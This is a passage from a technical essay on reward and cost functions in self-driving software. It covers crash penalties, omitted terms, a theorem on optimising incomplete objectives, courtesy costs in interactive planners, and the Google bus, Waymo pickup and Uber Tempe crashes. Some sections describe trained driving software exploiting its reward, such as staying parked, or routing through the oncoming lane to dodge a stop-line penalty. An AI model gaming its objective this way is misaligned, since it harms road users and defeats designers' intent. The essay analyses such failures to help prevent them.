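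A more serious objection is that a heavy crash penalty can prevent the software from learning to drive at all. Early in training, the software crashes often, so it may learn that doing nothing is safest. *DriveMind* (2025) similarly notes that when a reward function only penalises collisions, the best strategy is often to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

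### Reward functions from 2025 and 2026

The papers in the audit are six to nine years old, but the same test works on newer functions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. CaRL gives 100 points for completing the route and deducts 1 point for a collision, which also ends the trip.

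Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints. In their tests, which used the strictest penalties from training, a car lost 1 + 0.1v points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, or 2 points at 10 m/s.

The table assumes that a crash ends the trip, and it leaves out smaller terms for things such as speed and smoothness.

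| Reward function | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Trips per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 100 | 49 | 0 | None, because the crash scores higher than staying parked |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Sisask and colleagues, at 10 m/s | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Ethics-Aware*, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| *Ethics-Aware*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0 | 1.1 |

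Three of the four functions score the crash below staying parked, compared with two of nine in the audit. But they break even at around one trip per crash, while the two that passed in the audit broke even at about 26 and 6. The newer functions don't seem stricter, although four examples can't represent the whole field. The figures for *Ethics-Aware* also cover only its reward, and safe reinforcement learning typically limits risk separately.

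*Building reliable sim driving agents* also lets a car keep driving after a collision during training. A car that crashes once and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than it would get for staying parked.

Even with a low crash penalty, a completed trip always scores more than a crash. CaRL's reward function fails the test, but its planner scored 90.6 on Val14 in reactive traffic, close to PDM-Closed's 92. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the software wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. The size of the penalty matters more when the safe choice is to stay put, as it might be on an icy road or behind the stopped van.

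### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked in roughly the same way. They wrote a weighted sum, trained the software on it, watched how the car drove, and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues warn that this can fit the function too closely to the learning algorithm, training time and scenarios the team happened to use. But the process probably catches the most obvious loopholes, which may be why the audit found no catastrophic ones.

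*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar process. The researchers first rewarded the car for every second it kept moving forward. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously, so they rewarded high speed instead. They also added a bonus for driving in the rightmost lane, partly because the car would otherwise keep switching between two safe lanes.

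*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that many reward functions don't account for the driving context, and calls for a framework for validating them. Without such a framework, designers rely on noticing bad behaviour, and they may never see the effect of a missing term if it matters only in situations they haven't tested.

### What a missing term does

Leaving a factor out of a cost function gives it a weight of zero, so two trajectories that differ only in that factor score the same. Trajectories usually differ in other ways too, and then the smallest advantage on the remaining terms decides between them. If a cost function includes delay but not the effect on the driver behind, a trajectory that saves a tenth of a second will score better even if it forces that driver to make an emergency stop.

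Sisask and colleagues show this happening with stop lines. They trained their software through self-play, in which many copies of it drive around one another. They included no penalty for crossing a stop line because most of the lines on their map of Tartu, Estonia, only require a car to give way. They then tested 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines, which the software normally received as an input, only one encounter turned out differently. The tests therefore gave no sign that the software used the lines.

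Other terms can partly make up for a missing one. In CARLA, the same software did stop at stop signs when another vehicle was approaching, probably because it would have lost points for a collision. Of 117 stop-sign violations the researchers reviewed, 14% created a dangerous situation, and in most of the others there was no vehicle the car needed to respond to. The software did worse with pedestrians. It had no specific reward for yielding to them, and it stopped for only 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk.

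A reward function can also include a term that doesn't cover everything it is meant to. Sisask and colleagues penalised the car for crossing a red stop line, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the red-light violations they examined, the car avoided the penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane.

Designers can add the missing terms once they know about them. *CRAFT* (2026) applies a penalty of 2 for running a red light or violating a stop sign, compared with 5 for a collision before adjusting for impact speed.

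### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective eventually does more harm than good. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a machine's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The model assumes that:

- people's overall utility rises with every attribute, and the machine's objective rises with every attribute that it includes;
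- the attributes compete for limited resources, so once those run out, raising one means lowering another;
- each attribute has a minimum value; and
- the machine keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the highest score its objective allows.

In their first theorem, they prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one weren't, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its objective includes.

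Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. There are four attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same numbers work for an imaginary car whose score includes progress and smoothness but omits courtesy to other drivers and distance from cyclists:

| Progress and smoothness, each | Courtesy and distance, each | Car's score | Utility |
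|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The car's score and people's utility both rise up to the second row. After that, the score keeps rising while utility declines, falling by almost 2 points over the last 0.1-point gain in score. An engineer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

In this example, the damage stops when the omitted attributes reach zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It adds the condition that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, makes the result impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u. Under this condition, the machine will end up below any level of utility you choose, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

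Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this. One is to have the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that improving its score also improves utility, but that is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. Another is for people to keep updating the objective. A third theorem shows that small improvements in the score are safe if the objective includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and the machine doesn't waste resources. In the table, those attributes are progress and smoothness until all four attributes reach 5. At that point, people would need to change the objective or stop.

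This is compatible with the audit's warning about trial and error, because Knox and colleagues accept changes that bring the function closer to what people want from the drive. They object to changing the true reward merely to help a particular algorithm learn.

### Applying it to a planner with few candidates

A planner like PDM-Closed doesn't fit the model well because it chooses among 15 candidates and usually can't reach the extremes where the theorem's losses occur. If the options in the table stopped at the third row, the car would choose that row and utility would be 19.5, only slightly below the best possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises, and a short list of candidates limits this whether or not the designers intended it.

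PDM-Closed's terms are also capped, whereas the theorem assumes that more of an included attribute always increases the score. Once a car has the full score for time to collision, it gains nothing by sacrificing something else to increase that time further. Hard constraints also help by limiting how far an attribute can fall, but they protect only the attributes that designers thought to constrain.

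However, the planner chooses again several times a second, so small losses can add up. A car could edge closer to a cyclist over many plans even if each plan moved it only slightly. Training searches far more widely than a planner that ranks a few short trajectories. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on 300 million simulated steps in CARLA, which gives software many more chances to find behaviour that scores well but worsens something the reward omits. The theorem is therefore more relevant to trained driving software than to such a planner.

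A short list of candidates limits gradual losses, but a planner can still cause a crash without extreme optimisation. The car behind the stopped van had only three candidates, and omitting one input was enough to make it choose the dangerous one.

### Too many terms

Adding a term for everything can also cause problems, such as counting the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a function that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car counts under both. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and another 50 for repairs, hitting a bollard and damaging the car gets a penalty of 150, while hitting a pedestrian without damaging the car gets 100. The designer may not have intended that ranking, and it isn't apparent from either term alone.

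Overlaps like this are easy to create. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a safe time gap behind the vehicle ahead and penalties for a short time to collision. A car that follows too closely while gaining on the vehicle ahead could lose points under both. Overlap does less harm when one of the measures is a gate, which can set the whole score to zero. In PDM-Closed, an at-fault collision with another vehicle does this, so also failing the time-to-collision check doesn't change the score.

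Large safety penalties can also outweigh everything else in a reward function. *DriveMind* describes a reward function whose penalties produce comfortable but often overly conservative driving. Too many small rewards can lead to a similar result. When Jaeger and colleagues trained software on Roach's reward function with larger batches of data, it settled on not driving on many routes, because a stationary car scored well for position and orientation.

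The inputs need the same care. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, warn that giving the software too much poorly organised information can make learning slow or unstable. They recommend adding inputs that supply missing information and leaving out redundant ones.

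## The 2016 Google bus collision and the modelling of other drivers

In the stopped-van example, the planner pulled out because its forecast of the oncoming driver was wrong. A Google test car made a similar mistake in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016, when it moved into the path of a city bus. Google described the collision in a filing to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and in a monthly public report, Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016). (Google's self-driving project later became the company Waymo.)

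### The sandbags and the bus

The car, a Lexus with a test driver on board, was heading east on El Camino Real in a wide right-hand lane. It signalled a right turn and moved to the kerb side of the lane to pass vehicles waiting at a red light to go straight on. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped.

According to the DMV filing quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the light then turned green, a few cars passed, and the Lexus began to edge back towards the centre of the lane. The test driver saw a bus approaching in the left mirror but believed it would stop or slow. About three seconds later, the Lexus, travelling at less than 2 mph, hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph. The collision damaged the car's left front fender, a wheel and a sensor, and Google reported no injuries.

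The passage Crowe quotes mentions only the test driver's belief. In its public report, Google added that the car had detected the bus and predicted that the bus would yield "because we were ahead of it".

The prediction was physically plausible. At 15 mph, a bus covers about 20 m in three seconds. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 2 m/s², it could have stopped in about 18 m. The prediction was wrong about what the bus driver would choose to do, and Google suggested that he had probably assumed the car would stay put.

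Neither account mentions a cost function. But if the planner scored its options using a forecast that the bus would slow down, moving out would have received a low cost, as passing did in the van example.

The car was beside the kerb because, several weeks earlier, Google had begun programming its cars to keep to the right side of wide lanes before a turn so that drivers behind them could pass. This also meant that the car sometimes had to rejoin traffic within its own lane, and the software may have had little practice at predicting who would give way there.

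A planner that runs ten times a second makes about 30 plans in three seconds, and a car moving at 2 mph can stop almost immediately. Google didn't explain why none of the later plans corrected the mistake as the bus kept coming. The prediction may have depended too much on which vehicle was ahead and too little on whether the bus was slowing, in which case each new plan would have repeated the error.

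Google replayed the collision and thousands of variations of it in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles. This change gives vehicle type more influence on the forecast, but Google didn't say whether the software also got better at noticing that a particular driver wasn't yielding.

Google accepted "some responsibility", since there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved. The crash may have been the first time one of the company's autonomous cars hit another vehicle, according to *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (Shepardson, 2016). By then the cars had driven more than 1.3 million miles.

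### Two collisions with the same towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with NHTSA as recall 24E-013, describes how the tow truck was driving straight along a central turn lane while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

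The filing attributes the risk to a wrong forecast. A towed vehicle whose rear axle was turned sharply enough stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck, and Waymo's software "may have incorrectly predicted" where it would go. The filing leaves the field for the cause blank and doesn't say what the software predicted. The software might have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, or that it would move in the direction it was pointing.

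If so, a simpler forecast might have worked better. The pickup was moving steadily in one direction, whichever way it was facing. PDM-Closed assumes that everything keeps its current speed and direction, so it would have predicted the pickup's position roughly correctly, provided the sensors measured its motion correctly. More sophisticated predictors rely on how vehicles normally move, which can be a disadvantage when a vehicle moves abnormally.

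The second collision also shows that cars with the same software are likely to make the same wrong forecast, whereas two human drivers who met the pickup a few minutes apart might have reacted differently. The recall covered all 444 vehicles that had the software.

Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare" but prepared a software update. It began installing the update on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February, after discussing the collisions with NHTSA five times.

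The two cases need different remedies. The pickup's path didn't depend on what the Waymo cars did, so their software needed to predict its motion better. The bus driver could have reacted to the Google car, so the car's software needed to predict whether he would.

### Freezing when nobody makes room

If a designer responded to the bus collision by programming the planner to assume that nobody ever makes room, the car would fail in the opposite way. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, their study of robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

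Trautman and Krause conclude that this problem has little to do with either the individual predictions or the uncertainty in them. Poor predictions might seem to be the cause, because if it is uncertain where each person will be, the area the planner has to avoid grows until it fills the whole space.

Suppose a car needs a gap of four seconds to change lanes, and the vehicles in the next lane are travelling two seconds apart. A planner with a perfect forecast of what those drivers would do if left alone will never find a gap, because the forecast leaves out how they would react to the car trying to merge. A human driver would signal, edge over and wait for someone to ease off. Distelzweig and colleagues give the similar example of a driver who nudges towards the next lane to get the vehicle behind to yield.

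The omitted input here is how the car's own plan affects other people, and no choice of terms and weights can make up for leaving it out.

### Making the forecast depend on the plan

In 2016, Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan proposed a planner that accounts for how a human driver will respond to it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, build on the same approach, which places one optimisation inside another:

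Human's response: u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that minimises C_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Car's plan: u_R* = the u_R that minimises C_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current position and motion of both vehicles, u_R is the car's planned sequence of steering and speed commands, and u_H is the human's. C_R and C_H are their cost functions. For each plan it considers, the car finds the human response that would minimize C_H, then calculates C_R assuming the human responds that way. It picks the plan with the lowest C_R, carries out the first step, and plans again.

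Suppose a car wants to move into a lane where a human is driving slightly behind it. The costs in this table are invented.

| Car's plan | Human's cost if he keeps his speed | Human's cost if he slows | His best response | Car's cost if he keeps his speed | Car's cost if he responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 50 | 4 | Slow | 52 | 2 |
| Speed up and merge further ahead | 10 | 1 | Slow | 14 | 4 |
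| Let him pass and merge behind | 0 | 3 | Keep his speed | 7 | 7 |

A planner that assumes the other driver will keep his speed merges behind him, at a cost of 7. If a line of vehicles follows him closely, the same planner may never merge. The nested version models him as preferring to slow down rather than crash, so cutting in costs the car only 2.

To simplify the problem, the method assumes that the car knows the human's cost function and that the human only reacts to the car, without trying to influence it. Sun and colleagues also treat the human as an optimal planner over a short horizon when they calculate his response.

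These assumptions could have led to the same collision with the bus. A bus driver wants to avoid hitting a car, so the inner optimisation would probably predict that he brakes. But a driver who thinks the car will stay put isn't responding to its real plan. The nested method assumes he will yield because it is in his interest, rather than because the car is ahead, and either assumption can be wrong about a particular driver.

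### Why the car starts to cut in

The example shows a second problem, which occurs even when the forecast is right. The car cuts in close because the human's cost affects only his response and doesn't count towards the car's own score. If the car can rely on him to brake, forcing him to do so doesn't worsen its score.

Sun and colleagues observed that cars planned in this way cut people off, or inch forward at intersections to go first. They don't think this is always wrong, since a car sometimes needs to be assertive. But they argue that as planners get better at predicting people, the cost function has to capture more of what designers want.

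Older planners were also selfish in this sense, because their cost functions covered only their own safety and driving quality. This did little harm while they stayed out of other drivers' way, so the missing courtesy term went almost unnoticed until forecasts of other drivers' behaviour improved. This is one reason designers need to recheck a cost function when the rest of the software changes.

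### A cost for inconveniencing others

Sun and colleagues add a term for the extra cost that the car imposes on the human:

courtesy cost = max(0, human's cost given the car's plan − human's cost in the alternative)

total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

The weight λ (lambda) can be zero or any positive number. The "alternative" is a best case for the human, and subtracting its cost means the car isn't penalised for trouble it didn't cause. Without the subtraction, the car would be penalised for every delay the human suffered, which could make it too cautious.

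Because of the max, the car gets no reward for leaving the human better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

In the merging example, the alternative is that the human drives on undisturbed, at a cost of 0:

| Car's plan | Car's own cost | Courtesy cost | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 4 |
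|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Speed up and merge further ahead | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Let him pass and merge behind | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The car cuts in when λ is below about 0.67, merges further ahead when it is between 0.67 and 3, and merges behind when it is above 3. In dense traffic, a car with a very high λ may wait indefinitely for a gap it can enter without inconveniencing anyone. Too much courtesy can bring back the freezing problem, even with a perfect model of how people respond.

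Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, on a road at one-tenth scale. As λ rose, the car left more room when it merged in front of the human driver, until he no longer needed to slow down. When the human started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind him. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left across the human's path and made him brake, while the courteous car waited for him to pass.

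The choice of alternative can change who goes first. Sun and colleagues tried three, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help the human, or carries on as it was. In one scenario, the human wanted to turn right while the car came straight on from his left. The car slowed to let him go under the first two alternatives. Under the third, the car went first, because he would have had to wait anyway and so going first imposed no extra cost on him. None of the three alternatives refers to right of way, though people on a real road would expect it to decide who goes first.

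### Courtesy to one driver at another's expense

One of Sun and colleagues' scenarios closely resembles the stopped-van example, with a human driver approaching in the oncoming lane. The selfish car pulls out and makes the driver brake, while the courteous car waits for the driver to pass.

The researchers then added a third vehicle, behind the car, that might get in the human's way. The courtesy term covered only the human. When the term's weight was high enough, the car backed up to block the third vehicle, let the human through and then completed its own manoeuvre.

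Sun and colleagues present this as collaborative behaviour that may not be practical on real roads. They acknowledge that it is difficult to be courteous to many people at once. The behaviour is also a clear case of an omitted input. The cost function included inconvenience to one driver but not to the other, so the car reversed towards the driver who was left out.

### Estimating how courteous people are

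Sun and colleagues tested whether human drivers behave as if their cost function had a courtesy term, using 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the recordings, one with the term and one without. They used inverse reinforcement learning to look for the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. Adding a term usually improves the fit to the data used for learning, so they compared the two functions on the other 53 lane changes.

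The function with the courtesy term produced trajectories closer to those of the real drivers and left more space for the vehicle behind. This is reasonable evidence that people take the driver behind them into account, although it comes from one type of manoeuvre on one road.

Adding the term also changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from 20,800 to 196, while the weight on avoiding jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. The paper doesn't explain these changes, but the other terms may have been partly standing in for courtesy. If so, an engineer who adds a missing term can't assume that the old weights are still right.

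A weight learned from people measures how courteous drivers are, which may differ from how courteous a self-driving car should be. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might set λ above the human level, particularly for cars with no passengers. They describe the trade-off as difficult to set and offer no method for choosing the value.

### Solving the game with lists of trajectories

In the nested method, the car leads and the human only responds. BIBeR, the 2025 planner that did well on interPlan's lane changes, instead models every vehicle as adjusting to every other. It looks for something close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no vehicle could do better by changing only its own plan.

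Finding an exact equilibrium would take too long, so Distelzweig and colleagues work with fixed lists. SPDM supplies up to 128 candidate trajectories for the car. A learned predictor supplies five possible trajectories for each other vehicle, with a probability for each. The planner then goes through the vehicles one at a time and adjusts the weight of each trajectory according to how well it fits with what everyone else is likely to do:

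new weight = old weight × e^(c × R)

R is the trajectory's reward, which is lower if the trajectory collides with or comes too close to other vehicles' likely trajectories. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures confidence. Multiplying each trajectory's original probability by its weight, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the revised forecast.

For example, suppose the predictor gives the driver behind an 80% chance of keeping his speed and a 20% chance of slowing. The car is likely to merge, so keeping his speed gets a reward of −1.5 and slowing gets 0. With full confidence (c = 1), the chance that he slows rises from 20% to 53% after one round, and to 83% after a second if the rewards stay the same. With c = 0.5, it rises only to 35% after the first round.

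The confidence measure deals with the problem the bus collision exposed. BIBeR keeps checking whether the vehicle's movement better fits the revised prediction or the original one. If a driver was predicted to slow but doesn't, the confidence value c falls and the planner relies more on the original prediction. In the tests, this check improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score.

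BIBeR's cost function has no courtesy term, and it calculates progress and comfort only for its own car. Its costs for other drivers are therefore incomplete too, because in its model they lose nothing by slowing down or braking sharply. The predictor's original probabilities limit how much the planner can rely on such responses, since an unlikely response starts with a low probability.

The order of the updates also influences who gives way, although it has nothing to do with the traffic rules or with who arrived first. When the car is updated first, the others tend to adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues updated the car last, it adapted to the others, and its performance dropped significantly.

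### When modelling the response helps

In lane changes among human-like simulated drivers, BIBeR outperformed SPDM, which keeps a fixed forecast, mainly on safety margins. It passed the time-to-collision check in 26 of 30 scenarios, compared with SPDM's 20. But it made slightly less progress and passed the comfort check in only 22 scenarios, compared with SPDM's 28.

The advantage depended on the traffic. When a simple car-following formula controlled the other vehicles, BIBeR scored 81 in the lane changes and SPDM scored 84. BIBeR also scored slightly lower in ordinary scenarios with human-like drivers, with 87.4 on Val14 against SPDM's 88.5. Modelling how other drivers respond seems worthwhile mainly when the car needs someone to make room, and only if the model matches how those drivers behave.

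Forecasting each vehicle separately also helped. When Distelzweig and colleagues tried a predictor that forecasts all the vehicles jointly, BIBeR's Val14 score in reactive traffic fell from 90 to 82. They explain that a joint forecast already fixes the order in which vehicles go, which leaves BIBeR little room to find a better one.

The extra calculation slows planning. On one set of ordinary scenarios, BIBeR took 172 milliseconds before any rounds of adjustment, 183 after one round and 257 after ten. The first round provided most of the benefit, but even without the later ones, BIBeR would be too slow to plan ten times a second, which allows only 100 milliseconds per plan. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a more efficient implementation to meet that limit.

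Many planners, including Mosaic, still do without any of this.

### Three lane changes before an exit

*MPCFormer* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) again treats the car as leader. A neural network learns from recorded motorway traffic how vehicles influence one another, and predicts how the surrounding vehicles will react to the car's planned motion. The planner optimises the car's trajectory subject to those predicted reactions, with hard constraints that keep a minimum distance from every other vehicle.

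They tested the planner on a simulated California motorway, where the car had to change lanes three times in a short distance to reach its exit. The tests covered three levels of congestion and two driving styles, with 100 runs of each combination. For comparison, they also ran a rule-based planner that reacts passively to other vehicles and one that had learned by trial and error. The table shows averages across the six combinations.

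| Planner | Reached the exit | Missed the exit without a collision | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, rule-based | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| Learned by trial and error | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| MPCFormer | 94.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The passive planner's missed exits resemble the freezing problem, since it often found no acceptable way to change lanes. Waiting did not make it safe, as it collided in 106 of 600 runs, compared with 120 for the planner that had learned by trial and error and three for MPCFormer.

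Some of that difference may come from MPCFormer's hard constraints and different way of optimising rather than from modelling reactions. In their comparison of planners, Hu and colleagues didn't run a version with the same constraints and a fixed forecast, which is the comparison SPDM provided for BIBeR.

Their planner met its time limit more comfortably. The network took 50 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop, and the optimisation took another 25 to 95, depending on how far ahead it planned. The total stayed below the 200-millisecond limit, but that limit allows only five plans a second.

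MPCFormer's network predicts several possible reactions with a probability for each, and the planner uses only the most likely one. Hu and colleagues rejected a weighted average because it could make the model less responsive to the dominant interactions and miss the most likely behaviour. But if a bus driver has a 70% chance of yielding, the planner treats him as certain to yield. The distance constraints don't help, because they apply to the bus's predicted position. A planner could avoid this by scoring each plan against several reactions separately and weighting each score by the probability of that reaction, as in the van example's row for the chance that the oncoming driver doesn't slow.

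The cost function's six terms cover the car's position along the road, speed, acceleration, position across the road, heading and steering. None of them covers the effect on other drivers, and the test measures, which include the car's success rate, journey time, speed and following distance, don't either. A planner that reached the exit by making several other drivers brake hard would score as well as one that found a natural gap.

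## Crashes in which the software lost or discarded what it had seen

In the bus and pickup collisions, the cars detected the other vehicle but probably predicted its movement wrongly. A car can also make a bad decision because its software has lost or discarded information it had a moment earlier. This happened in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and apparently in a Waymo collision in 2026. It may also have contributed to a Cruise crash in San Francisco in 2023.

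Driving software needs memory to make even simple forecasts. A single scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, shows where a pedestrian is but not which way she is walking. To calculate her direction and speed, the software compares her position across several scans, which engineers call tracking. Suppose she is 6 m to the left of the car's path, and a second later she is 4.6 m from it. She is approaching at 1.4 m/s, so she will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the software deletes the earlier position, it has only her current distance from the path. If it then assumes that she is standing still, it predicts that she will never enter the path.

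### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away.

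Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a goal that depended on its class. It generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. It gave no goal to an object classified as "other", which it treated as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the pedestrian's measured speed to predict that the person would cross, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

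Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier tracking history. The table shows how this affected the forecasts for Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
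| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually |
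| 0.02 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The car did slow slightly before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software also got Herzberg's path wrong when a class lasted long enough for it to build up some tracking history, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds. It predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there, but she was walking across the lane. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, the software may have given more weight to an assumption about how vehicles normally move than to the movement it observed.

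The plan to steer around her also relied on the wrong forecast. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, and the planned path passed her on the side she was walking towards. The plan might have worked if she had been stationary, but within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to make it impossible.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could probably have predicted her path from her speed. It could probably also have done so by keeping her tracking history each time her classification changed, even if it never settled on what she was. Software that carries forward a probability for each class, like the prediction model that Shah and colleagues tested, has less need to discard that history when the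 most likely class changes.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

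If the situation was still dangerous after the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it alerted the safety driver and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe. As with a hard constraint, once the car could not avoid Herzberg, how hard it braked did not depend on whether it would hit her at 39 mph or at a much lower speed.

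A rough calculation shows how much each part of the design mattered. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The car therefore needed a little over 40 m to stop from 45 mph, and had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it reached her, when the software still predicted that she would stay in the left lane. By the time it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within the limits. Braking without delay at that moment, within the same limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 30 mph.

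The limits probably made more difference than the delay. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If it had reached that level almost instantly at 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have nearly stopped by the time it hit her.

Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the collision, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors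 worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the car, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for five seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

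Uber's emergency design depended on the safety driver taking over, yet the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began. The delay applied whether or not she was watching the road, so her attention was another omitted input, even though the rule only made sense if she was paying attention.

The NTSB blamed several contributing factors on the company's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and too few measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

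The company's failures explain only why nothing compensated for the lost tracking history, so they don't make the software faults less important. The car was a test vehicle, and its developers expected it to make mistakes, so they needed to plan for mistakes that the safety driver might miss.

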